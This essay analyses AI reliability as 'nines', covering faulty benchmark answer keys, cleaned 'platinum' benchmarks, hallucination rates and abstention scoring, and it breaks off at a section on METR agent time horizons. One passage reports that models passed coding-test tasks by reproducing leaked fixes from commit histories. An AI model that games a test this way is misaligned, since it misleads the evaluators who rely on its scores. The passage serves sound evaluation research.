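Even for speech recognition, the record is too short to show whether each nine takes as long as the last. The word error rate fell from 43% in 1995 to 4.3% in 2021, which is one nine in 26 years, but those results come from more than one set of recordings. On the 2000 test alone, the improvement is about two-thirds of a nine. Another nine would bring the published rate down to 0.43%, far below the roughly two points of error that the uncorrected transcripts add.

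## Benchmark scores near 100%: real errors and faulty answer keys

Language model benchmarks have faulty answer keys, much as the Switchboard test had faulty transcripts. Percentage scores also make progress near the top look smaller than it is. Going from 98% to 99% halves the failures, as going from 90% to 95% does, while going from 50% to 60% removes only a fifth of them.

### Halving times on well-known tests

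The table below shows record scores as failure rates. The ImageNet figures are the winning top-five error rates in its annual competition. Most of the MMLU and GPQA scores come from *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025), which lists the best scores at each test's release and in early 2025. The latest GPQA score comes from CodeSOTA, a site that collects benchmark results.

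SWE-bench Verified has 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects, each with hidden tests that a model's fix must pass. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives its scores, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* gives those for SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test built in a similar way. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. The best systems solved only a few percent when it came out in March 2025, and Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4% by July 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

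| Test | Period | Failure rate | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (top five) | 2012 to 2015 | 15.3% to 3.6% | 17 months |
| ImageNet (top five) | 2015 to 2017 | 3.6% to 2.3% | 36 months |
| MMLU | 2020 to 2024 | 51.1% to 7.7% | 18 months |
| GPQA | Late 2023 to January 2025 | 61.2% to 20.3% | 9 months |
| GPQA | January to November 2025 | 20.3% to 8.1% | 8 months |
| SWE-bench Verified | Six months to February 2026 | 25.1% to 19.1% | 15 months |
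| SWE-Bench Pro | Eight months to 2026 | 76.7% to 19.7% | 4 months |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 to July 2026 | About 97% to 9.6% | 5 months |

The time AI failure rates take to halve varies ninefold across tests, so no single number describes how fast they fall. The failure rate on GPQA has fallen at the steadiest pace, while the halving time on ImageNet doubled. But none of these series reaches two nines (99%), and most barely reach one (90%).

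Some of the halving times also depend on which tasks were scored. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI scored GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks, while later Anthropic models ran all 500. The SWE-bench Verified row starts with GPT-5's 74.9% and ends with Claude Opus 4.5's 80.9%. If GPT-5 had failed all 23 missing tasks, its score on the full set would have been 71.5%, and the halving time would be 10 months. If it had passed them all, the halving time would be 18 months.

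The last GPQA row dates the record 91.9% to November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, the model that achieved it. CodeSOTA lists the score under April 2026, and using that date would lengthen the halving time from 8 months to 11. Error rates also depend on the reasoning effort setting. On ARC-AGI-2, Claude Opus 5 failed 9.6% of tasks at maximum effort and 11.7% at the lower "high" setting, a difference equal to about six weeks of progress at the rate in the table.

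The largest break comes from a new version of SWE-Bench Pro. Scale Labs, part of Scale AI, the data company that created the test, now ranks models on the second version. By October 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 99.4% on it. Joining the two series would show the failure rate dropping from 19.7% to 0.6%, about one and a half nines, within a year. Some of that drop must come from changes to the test, so the two scores don't belong on one curve.

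### Why the second nine seldom appears

Vendrow and colleagues describe a common life cycle for benchmarks. Researchers publish a test on which the best models score below 50%. Scores rise and then level off, often at 90% to 95%. People then call the test saturated, blame the remaining errors on its answer key, and move to a harder one.

The test-makers' own numbers fit this account. The best scores that Vendrow and colleagues found were 92.3% on MMLU, 93.7% on SVAMP (simple arithmetic word problems), 94.8% on MATH (competition problems) and 96.8% on GSM8K (grade-school word problems), or between 1.1 and 1.5 nines. Some developers had already stopped reporting GSM8K scores.

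Coding tests followed the same path faster. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) said it was adding SWE-Bench Pro to its dashboard because models were nearing the ceiling of earlier tests. Leading models scored above 70% on SWE-bench Verified at the time, but Scale Labs measured them at about 23% on the new test. The models hadn't become worse, but changing tests reset their published reliability to about a tenth of a nine.

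So the published record covers almost entirely first nines, which makes it hard to tell whether the second takes as long. Vendrow and colleagues argue that because researchers drop tests at this point, developers also have little incentive to remove the last few percent of errors.

### How a faulty key looks like a stall

Suppose that 5% of a test's reference answers are wrong, so that a correct answer to any of those questions counts as a failure. If the model's true failure rate is f, its measured failure rate is

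5% + 95% × f

With a true failure rate of 2%, the test shows 6.9%. The next table starts at 16% and halves the true rate every year.

| Year | True failure rate | Measured failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 20.2% |
| 2 | 8% | 12.6% |
| 3 | 4% | 8.8% |
| 4 | 2% | 6.9% |
| 5 | 1% | 6.0% |
| 6 | 0.5% | 5.5% |

Between years four and six, the model's true failure rate falls fourfold, while the measured rate falls by a fifth. Someone reading only the scores would estimate a halving time of six years instead of one. Even that small improvement would be hard to detect, because on a 500-question test the drop from 6.9% to 6.0% is about five questions, less than the standard error.

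Subtracting the floor works only if its size is known precisely. If an estimated 4% to 6% of the answers in the key are wrong, a measured error rate of 6.0% is consistent with a true error rate anywhere from zero to 2%, which means a reliability of 1.7 nines or more.

### What audits of the answer keys found

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to find labels that looked wrong in ten widely used test sets, then had people check them. They estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, and at least 6% in ImageNet. The top prediction of Zhai and colleagues' best ImageNet model didn't match the label on 9.55% of photographs, so wrong labels could account for a large part of its measured errors.

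*Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) estimates that about 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain an error, based on a sample that 14 experts re-annotated by hand, checking the original source where they could find it. Vendrow and colleagues independently checked 100 of the same questions. They agreed with the experts on 99 and found that, on the other, an expert had changed a right answer to a wrong one.

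In coding tests, the answer key is a set of automatic checks that a program must pass. OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to get rid of bad checks. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. In early 2026, OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had serious faults, which is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole test.

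In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that weren't in the problem description. One problem was to change how a tool reads type hints, but its tests imported a function called get_annotation, so a working fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One problem described a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that fixed three bugs.

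OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement and later audited it too. An automated filter flagged 286 of its 731 public tasks. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of the flagged tasks broken (27.4% of the public tasks). Five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of research-grade mathematics problems, had the highest share of errors. Expert mathematicians had reviewed each problem, and Epoch AI estimated from second reviews of a random subsample that about one in 20 needed correction. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a full review, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* put the share at 42%. Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12. Among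 the 50 hardest, it corrected 12 and removed seven.

The estimated error rate rose from 5% to 42% when reviewers looked harder. Something similar happened with SWE-bench Verified, which Epoch AI had earlier described as having a relatively low error rate. Early estimates of how many questions are faulty should be treated as minimums, and AI models are now making the faults easier to find.

These errors mostly affect models' scores, not their rankings. Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting the labels left the models' relative rankings unaffected. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the FrontierMath corrections raised scores across the board and left rankings broadly similar. That is reassuring for anyone choosing between models, but a model's number of nines depends on its score.

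### Models can pass faulty questions

The worked example assumes that a model fails every faulty question, but real models pass some of them. The best model passed 587 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks (80.3%). If 200 of the 731 were broken, only 531 were sound, so that model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. If 249 were broken, as the engineers counted, it must have passed at least 105.

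Some of those tasks have tests that are too lenient and accept an incomplete fix. The agent review put 4.1% of the benchmark (30 tasks) in that category, and the engineers put 9.4% (69 tasks) there. That leaves at least 26 tasks by the agent review's count, or 36 by the engineers', that the model passed even though the tests were too strict or the instructions were misleading or incomplete.

A model can pass such a task if it has seen the answer. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task description didn't call for, and the model's reasoning showed that it knew the parameter from the software's release notes. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce parts of some original fixes or problem descriptions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly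 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models copied fixes from the projects' commit histories on SWE-Bench Pro, and that the ranking firm Artificial Analysis dropped the test for that reason.

Overly strict tests can raise the measured failure rate by rejecting good work, and lenient or leaked tests can lower it by accepting work that wouldn't succeed elsewhere. The measured rate can also fall below its apparent floor when models learn the test's mistakes.

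### Simple tests with the faults removed

Vendrow and colleagues studied what models still get wrong once a test's own errors are removed. They sampled between 109 and 600 questions from each of 15 older tests of mathematics, logic, table reading, text comprehension, common sense and image understanding. After giving every question to several leading models, they read each one that at least one model had missed, correcting wrong reference answers and removing questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete. They called the results *platinum* benchmarks, on which a perfect score should be possible.

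One discarded GSM8K question starts with ten cattle stalls and later refers to twenty. A discarded question from a reading test reads "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?" because someone changed one word of an answerable question to make it unanswerable.

The 24 models dated from January 2025 or earlier, so the results below are history. The failure rates are averages over the models.

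| Test | Faulty questions | Failure rate before cleaning | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP | 30 of 300 | 6.3% | 1.6% |
| GSM8K | 27 of 300 | 3.4% | 1.9% |
| Worst of three reading tests | 90 of 250 | 22.5% | 6.0% |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 5 of 200 | 8.3% | 7.7% |

On SVAMP, cleaning the benchmark cut the measured failure rate to a quarter, a gain of 0.6 of a nine, without any change to the models. On Winograd, cleaning barely changed the rate because the errors there were real. More than half the models missed a question in which someone stirs coffee with a pen and finds that "it" got full of ink. The models had to say whether "it" was the pen or the coffee.

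The GSM8K row also shows that faulty questions can set only a weak lower limit on measured error rates. There were 27 faulty questions, but cleaning removed only about five errors per model. The average model gave the expected answer to roughly four-fifths of the faulty questions, either because it read them as the question-writer had or because it had seen the answers.

The best model, OpenAI's o1 at its highest effort setting, did much better than the averages. It made 13 mistakes on the 2,752 cleaned text questions, most of which a schoolchild could answer, and none on ten of the 14 text tests. Its failure rate was 0.5%, which is beyond the second nine (99% reliability). Mistral Small, the worst of the 24 models, got about 10% wrong.

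Newer models were not always more reliable. Vendrow and colleagues average each model's failure rates over five kinds of task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average fell from 1.83% to 1.08% between its June and October 2024 versions, while GPT-4o's rose from 2.40% in August to 2.48% in November. The newest model compared, o3-mini from January 2025, averaged 3.18%, against 0.75% for the larger o1 from a month earlier. Most of o3-mini's mistakes came from a single reading test, where it missed 35 of 164 questions and o1 missed five. The researchers have since released a cleaned version of GSM8K and a public leaderboard, both listed in MadryLab's *Platinum Benchmarks*.

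When Vendrow and colleagues cleaned benchmarks, they read only the questions that at least one model had missed, so a faulty question stayed in if every model gave the expected answer. Some cleaned tests have as few as 100 questions, too few to tell a failure rate of zero from 1%.

### An exhausted test or a tail of hard cases

When a curve flattens at 92%, the remaining questions may be faulty, or they may be sound questions that models can't answer. For MMLU, the published numbers are consistent with either explanation. The best model in the table above got 7.7% of the questions wrong, and about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. If the model missed every faulty question, it missed only 1.3% of the sound ones. If it missed only a fifth of the faulty ones, as the average model did on GSM8K, it missed about 7% of the sound ones. The two estimates differ by 0.7 of a nine. *The Rise and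 Fall of G in AGI* fitted a curve to MMLU scores and obtained a 6% error floor, which seems to support the first estimate, but the match may be a coincidence.

Repeating a test separates occasional slips from hard questions, but it can't distinguish hard questions from those with wrong answer keys, because the model is marked wrong on both every time. The benchmark studies that found many hard tasks among agents' failures may therefore have counted some faulty tasks as hard. Other researchers have found faulty tasks in the customer-service test τ-bench.

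Comparing different models' answers gives a better clue. Vendrow and colleagues expected strong models to reject a wrong reference answer and to disagree with one another when a question is ambiguous. But most models can also make the same mistake, as they did with the coffee and the pen, so someone still has to read the question.

Engineers audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that o3 had trouble with and found that both real errors and faulty problems contributed to its failures. About 82 of the problems were faulty. The engineers found no serious fault in the other 56, or 11% of the test, and o3 still couldn't solve them reliably. Auditing only failures can only raise a score, because it misses lenient tests that pass bad work. A fair correction also has to include a sample of the problems the model was marked as solving.

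The strongest evidence that some of the remaining errors are real comes from writing new questions of the same kind. Vendrow and colleagues noticed that some models, when asked which of two events happened second, named the first. They generated more such questions, and three models got over 85% of them wrong. The June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet made a different mistake. Asked how many six-seat buses a school needs for 4,422 students, it correctly calculated exactly 737, then rounded up to 738. It made this mistake 20% of the time on similar problems whose answer is a prime number. The first pattern is a hard case and the second is a slip, but neither comes from a faulty answer key.

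If developers also published a score on only the sound questions, readers could see whether a flat error curve starts falling again. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, wants every leaderboard to include a separate score for any cleaner subset of its questions, along with audit results, checks for leaked answers and a list of the hidden requirements in the tests.

Harder tasks can also show differences between models that easier tasks no longer do. On the full second version of SWE-Bench Pro, the top three models have failure rates of 0.6%, 0.8% and 0.9%, with margins of error of about half a percentage point, so these scores don't show which is best. On the version Scale Labs labels "hard", Claude Opus 5 fails 2.0% of tasks and the next two models fail 7.8% each.

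## Hallucination rates from one model generation to the next

Most of the tests described so far mark an answer as right or wrong. On a factual question, a model can also say that it doesn't know. A *hallucination* is a false statement that a model presents as fact, so declining to answer never counts as one. Developers can therefore lower a model's hallucination rate by getting it to decline more often, even if it has learned nothing new.

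Published hallucination rates come from three kinds of test, which give very different numbers. Some tests use questions that a model has to answer from memory. OpenAI's SimpleQA, for instance, has about 4,000 short factual questions, and the company's in-house PersonQA covers facts about people. Other tests have the model summarize a document and count the statements that the document doesn't support. The rest check the claims models make in ordinary use, often with web search switched on.

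Tests on supplied text have the least public data. The Day After AI's *ChatGPT 5.1 vs Rivals* reported in 2025 that several rivals did better than OpenAI's flagship models on these tests, but it compared companies at a single date, so it doesn't show a trend. The figures below are for the other two kinds of test.

### Right, wrong and declined

Suppose a model knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions and would guess correctly on one in ten of the others. If it declines whenever it doesn't know, it gets 40 right and none wrong. If it always guesses, it gets 46 right and 54 wrong. Accuracy (the share of all questions a model gets right) and error rate (the share it gets wrong) can therefore rise together when the model declines fewer questions.

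### The reversal of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, reasoning models that work through a problem at length before answering. Both hallucinated more often on OpenAI's tests than o1, its reasoning model from December 2024 (OpenAI, 2025).

| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | Neither | Right, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 75% |
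| PersonQA | o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 64% |
| PersonQA | o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 43% |
| SimpleQA | o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% | 52% |
| SimpleQA | o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% | 49% |
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% | 20% |

OpenAI published the "right" and "wrong" columns. The last two columns follow from those, assuming each model declined every question it got neither right nor wrong.

OpenAI had expected o4-mini to do badly because smaller models know less about the world. That can't be the whole explanation, since o3-mini, another small reasoning model, had hallucinated on only 14.8% of PersonQA questions. OpenAI explained o3's result by saying that the model makes more claims overall, so it makes more correct claims and more false ones, but added that more research was needed.

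The PersonQA figures fit that explanation. Out of every 100 questions, o3 answered 29 more than o1 and got 12 more right and 17 more wrong, so it was the better model by accuracy alone. If o3 did as well as o1 on the questions o1 answered, it got only about 41% of the extra ones right.

In IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations*, the IBM engineer Chris Hay blamed training. He argued that reinforcement learning rewards a model for a right answer and never for "I don't know", so the model learns to guess. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, researchers in Switzerland and Germany who built the HalluHard test found that models that reasoned more wrote longer answers with more claims, and so had more chances to be wrong. The software developer Willison (2025) doubted that the PersonQA result deserved dozens of headlines, because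 he could find no further details of the test.

OpenAI's next small reasoning model makes it unlikely that reasoning itself was to blame. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares gpt-5-thinking-mini, from August 2025, with o4-mini on SimpleQA. (The o4-mini figures differ slightly from those in April.)

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
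| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% |

The error rate fell almost threefold, or nearly half a nine. The newer model got slightly fewer questions right, so all of the improvement came from declining to answer. It was good at choosing which questions to decline. If o4-mini had declined 52% of the questions at random, it would have got about 12% right and 36% wrong.

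Whether reliability improved depends on what counts as a failure. The share of questions that did not get a correct answer rose from 76% to 78%, while the share that got a false answer fell from 75% to 26%.

### Why training on true text still produces false statements

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the OpenAI paper behind that comparison, argues that pre-training creates hallucinations and that the usual way of scoring models preserves them.

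Their argument about pre-training starts from the simpler problem of telling true statements from false ones. They consider a set of plausible statements, of which V are valid and E are errors, and suppose the training text contains only valid ones. A trained model assigns each statement a probability, so it can be used as a classifier that accepts a statement as valid if its probability is above 1/E and rejects it otherwise. They then test the classifier on a mixture in which half the statements come from the training text and half are errors picked at random.

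The classifier can make two kinds of mistake, and each implies that the model produces false statements:

- **It accepts an error.** The model gives that error a probability above 1/E. If the classifier accepts a tenth of all the errors, the model must therefore produce errors at least a tenth of the time.
- **It rejects a valid statement.** Suppose the rejected valid statements make up a tenth of the training text. If the model's probabilities match the text overall, it also spends about a tenth of its output on rejected statements. Valid statements can account for only a little of that, because each has a probability of at most 1/E and there are far fewer valid statements than errors. Most of the tenth must therefore be errors.

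The classifier's mistake rate is the average of these two rates, so doubling it gives their sum:

error rate ≥ 2 × (classifier's mistake rate) − V/E − δ

The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability the model gives to accepted statements and their share of the training text. Pre-training pushes δ towards zero, because whenever there is a gap, scaling those probabilities up or down would lower the loss.

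For birthdays, V/E is tiny, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If someone's birthday isn't in the training text, no classifier can do better than a coin toss on it. The classifier's 50% mistake rate then means the model gets the birthday wrong almost every time it states one.

The result applies to models that fit their training text closely. A program that looked up answers in a fixed list and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but its δ would be large. Reinforcement learning can also disturb the fit. OpenAI found that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterward, which supports Hay's explanation.

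### Facts that appear once

Kalai and colleagues use a method devised by Alan Turing to estimate how many facts a training text lacks. In a large sample, the share of examples that appear exactly once roughly equals the chance that the next example will be new. Feldman's image classifiers had the same problem with rare kinds of picture.

For facts with no pattern behind them, the paper concludes that a pre-trained model's error rate is at least about the share of training facts that appear once, which it calls the *singleton rate*, s. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. With N training examples, the full bound is

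error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where E is now the number of wrong answers per question. With s = 20%, E = 364 and δ = 0, the bound is 7.7% for a million examples and 18.9% for a billion. Kalai and colleagues also show that a well-calibrated method can keep its error rate from going much above s, so the bound is nearly as tight as it can be.

Other hallucinations become less common as models improve. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled out the word and correctly counted one. A model's hallucination rate can therefore fall quickly while better reasoning removes mistakes like these, then slowly once most of the remaining errors are about facts that rarely appeared in its training data.

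### How much confidence makes a guess worthwhile

Kalai and colleagues looked at how ten popular benchmarks score "I don't know". Nine, including GPQA and SWE-bench, gave it no credit, the same as a wrong answer. Guessing can't lower a model's score on such a test, so a model asked for someone's birthday does better on average by guessing a random date, with a 1-in-365 chance of being right, than by declining to answer.

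Suppose instead that a right answer earns one point, declining earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses k points. A model with a probability p of being right can expect p − k(1 − p) points from answering, which is more than zero when

p > k/(1 + k)

To set the break-even confidence at t, the penalty has to be t/(1 − t). Kalai and colleagues propose stating t in the instructions for each question, so that a model can adjust to it. (For t = 75%, they print a penalty of 2, but their formula gives 3.)

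The table applies this rule to an invented model. The model's confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions and always matches its accuracy, so 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Break-even confidence | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 1 | 50% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 50% |
| 3 | 75% | 21.9% | 3.1% | 75% |
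| 9 | 90% | 9.5% | 0.5% | 90% |

The error rate falls a hundredfold, or two nines, between the first row and the last, without any increase in the model's knowledge. But the model goes from answering every question to answering one in ten. In this example, each additional nine leaves the user with about a third as many answers as before.

On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini leads gpt-5-thinking-mini by 24 points to 22 when wrong answers carry no penalty. Deducting more than about 0.04 of a point for each wrong answer would put gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead.

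### Objections

Kate Soule, who works on IBM's Granite models, pointed out that a model that answers every question with "I don't know" isn't very useful. If wrong answers are penalized, that model scores zero, so any model with a positive score beats it. But a ranking by error rate alone would put it first. In September 2026, the model with the lowest hallucination rate on one widely used test, at 1%, was MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that probably knows little and declines to answer nearly every question.

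A second objection concerns what counts as true. *Innovation* (2026) notes that in Kalai and Vempala's earlier version of the theory, a fact is a statement that the source of the training documents could produce. A model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating whenever it said something absent from Wikipedia, even if it was true. The 2025 paper avoids this by letting the set of errors be any set of plausible statements, but its singleton bound still covers only facts that can't be worked out from other facts.

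Kalai and colleagues say that a model that matched its training distribution perfectly would make no errors but would need a prohibitive amount of data. Their lower bound on the error rate falls as facts that appeared once in the training data start to appear repeatedly. Storchan (2026), in *IA : le modèle économique de ChatGPT repose sur les hallucinations*, overstates their result by writing that they prove a larger training corpus can't eliminate errors.

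Search gives a model answers it never memorised, but Kalai and colleagues argue that accuracy-only scoring still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing conclusive. They add that search may not help with miscalculations.

The weakest part of the paper is its claim that hallucinations persist because of benchmarks. In August 2025, most leading benchmarks gave no credit for declining to answer, but OpenAI still released a model that declined half of SimpleQA's questions. Developers can evidently train models to abstain before benchmarks start rewarding it. The paper also leaves open how best to train for abstention. Vempala, one of its authors, told IBM that penalising "I don't know" less during pre-training might have other undesirable consequences.

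### Newer models on questions from memory

In November 2025 Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience, a test that penalises wrong answers. It has 6,000 expert-level questions on subjects such as law, health and software. A model's net score is in effect the percentage it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong. A wrong answer therefore loses one point, and answering raises a model's expected score only if the answer is more than 50% likely to be right.

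At the benchmark's launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that even the best models scored only slightly above zero, the score a model would get by declining every question. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus led because it made few errors, while OpenAI's and xAI's models did well because they knew more. Soon afterwards, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that four of 40 models had positive scores.

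| Date | Highest net score | Model |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 (launch) | 4.8 | Claude 4.1 Opus |
| November 2025 | 13 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| April 2026 | 33 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview |
| September 2026 | 44 | GPT-6 Astra |

The firm also publishes a *hallucination rate*, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, rather than by all questions. A model that got 90% right and 10% wrong would have a rate of 100%. This makes some comparisons misleading. In *Bigger models are not the way*, arrowtsx (2026) used the measure to argue that GPT-5.5, at 86%, hallucinates three times as much as the smaller GLM-5.2, at 28%. If a model with a 28% rate got 20% of the questions right, it would be wrong on 22% of all questions. GPT-5.5 was wrong on 37%, less than twice as many.

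That 37% comes from Artificial Analysis's April results, in which GPT-5.5 had 57% accuracy and a net score of 20. In September, Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5.1 an accuracy of 67% and a net score of 43, so it was wrong on 24%. The accuracy leader's error rate was therefore 13 points lower in September than in April. Unlike on SimpleQA, most of the drop came from more right answers, which accounted for ten points. The other three came from more questions declined or partly answered.

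In the September ranking, GPT-6 Astra had a net score of 44. Its accuracy was at most 65%, since it was not among the top three, so it was wrong on at most 21% of questions, compared with 37% for GPT-5.5, from the same company.

The scores can't be extended past September because Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* dropped the questions that had become too easy. That lowered most models' scores, but Fable 5.1's rose from 43 to 46. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads the new version with 54.

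| Model, on version 1.1 | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% |

I have worked out some of these shares from the published scores

These figures may be a point out. Gemini 4 Carbon answers fewer questions correctly than Fable 5.1 but gives about a fifth as many false answers. Carbon scores higher if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about half a point, and Fable 5.1 scores higher if it is less. *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Martindale, 2026) described Carbon as the least likely to hallucinate, but Artificial Analysis' own hallucination rate is 11% for Carbon and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Argon's net score is no higher than 46, so it can't have got more than about 48% of the questions right.

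Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview declined to answer even more often on a multilingual test of facts. hugobowne's *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports that it answered "Unsure" to 55.2% of the questions and got 12.1% wrong, the lowest error rate of the models compared.

### False claims in ordinary use

OpenAI has also published error rates for conversations that resemble ordinary ChatGPT use. According to Creative Collaboration's *OpenAI says GPT-5 hallucinates less* (2025), OpenAI reported in August 2025 that 9.6% of GPT-5's claims were incorrect, compared with 12.9% of GPT-4o's. Later figures, which Aigazine took from the GPT-5.2 system card, are much lower.

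| Model | Incorrect claims | Answers with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

GPT-5's error rate is 9.6% in one set of results and 1.1% in the other because the tests and the versions of the model differed. Joining the two sets would show the error rate falling from 12.9% to 0.8%, or 1.2 nines, but most of that drop would come from the change of test. GPT-5.2 Thinking has about two nines of reliability per claim but only 1.2 per answer.

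HalluHard gives a much worse picture of the same model. Its 950 opening questions cover legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, and each leads to two follow-up questions. The Decoder reports these average hallucination rates:

| Model | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | – |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 53.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 60% | about 30% |

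Search helped most in reducing citations of sources that don't exist. On the research questions, it cut Opus 4.5's rate of faulty references from 38.6% to 7%. Claims that the cited source didn't support fell by a smaller proportion, from 83.9% to 29.5%. A model can still misreport a document it has found. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra on an internal benchmark, against 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, an improvement of nearly half a nine. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found that OpenAI changed the two figures to 2% and 9.4% on launch day and later changed them back. OpenAI told her that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, which is as large as the rate it reported for Astra. Two Stanford researchers complained that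 OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many questions the test contains.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports a test on conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors, in which Astra made substantially fewer errors than Sol. OpenAI warns that error rates on these conversations are far higher than in normal use. Selecting conversations this way can also exaggerate progress. If an old and a new model each got 5% of answers wrong, but on unrelated questions, the new model would get only 5% of the old model's mistakes wrong and would look 20 times better.

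The same problem may affect OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.5 Instant. Claimer's *Public evidence library* records OpenAI's report that the model made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than GPT-5.3 Instant in user-flagged conversations and 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims on medical, legal and financial prompts.

### Whether any rate halves steadily

The table lists the comparisons in which the same test covers successive models from one company, with approximate halving times.

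| Test | Models | Error rate | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | o1 to o3 | 16% to 33% | None (it doubled in four months) |
| SimpleQA | o4-mini to gpt-5-thinking-mini | 75% to 26% | 2.6 months |
| AA-Omniscience v1 | GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra | 37% to at most 21% | 6 months or less |
| HalluHard, no search | GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 Thinking | 71.8% to 53.8% | 10 months |
| Incorrect claims in chats | GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 Thinking | 1.1% to 0.8% | 9 months |
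| Chat answers with a major error | GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 Thinking | 7.3% to 5.8% | 12 months |

None of these series shows a steady halving time. Most have only two points, too few to test for one. The two chat series have three points, but their rates rose before they fell, and the PersonQA rate only rose.

Hallucination rates have also fallen for different reasons, and these improvements are unlikely to continue at the same pace. More abstention accounts for the whole improvement on SimpleQA. It can happen within one generation, but it can't reduce errors further on questions the model already declines. Knowing more accounts for most of the difference between GPT-5.5 and Fable 5.1, and the singleton bound suggests that this gets harder as the missing facts get rarer. Looking things up halved Opus 4.5's rate on HalluHard without any change to the model. OpenAI says that some models now get almost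 everything right on SimpleQA, presumably by searching the web.

A lower hallucination rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model can do more work alone. On questions like those in SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini would leave 52 of every 100 unanswered and get 26 of the other 48 wrong. A user would have to find the 52 missing answers elsewhere and check the 48 the model gave.

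## How long a task AI agents can complete at 50% and at 80% success

The work people want to give AI agents can take hundreds of steps. METR measures agents by the length of task they can finish, and it reports each model's time horizon at both 50% and 80% success.

The two horizons together show how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If both horizons double at the same steady pace, METR's formula implies that the log-odds of success on a task of any fixed length rise at a constant rate. The failure rate on that task eventually falls tenfold at regular intervals.

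### How METR measures a time horizon

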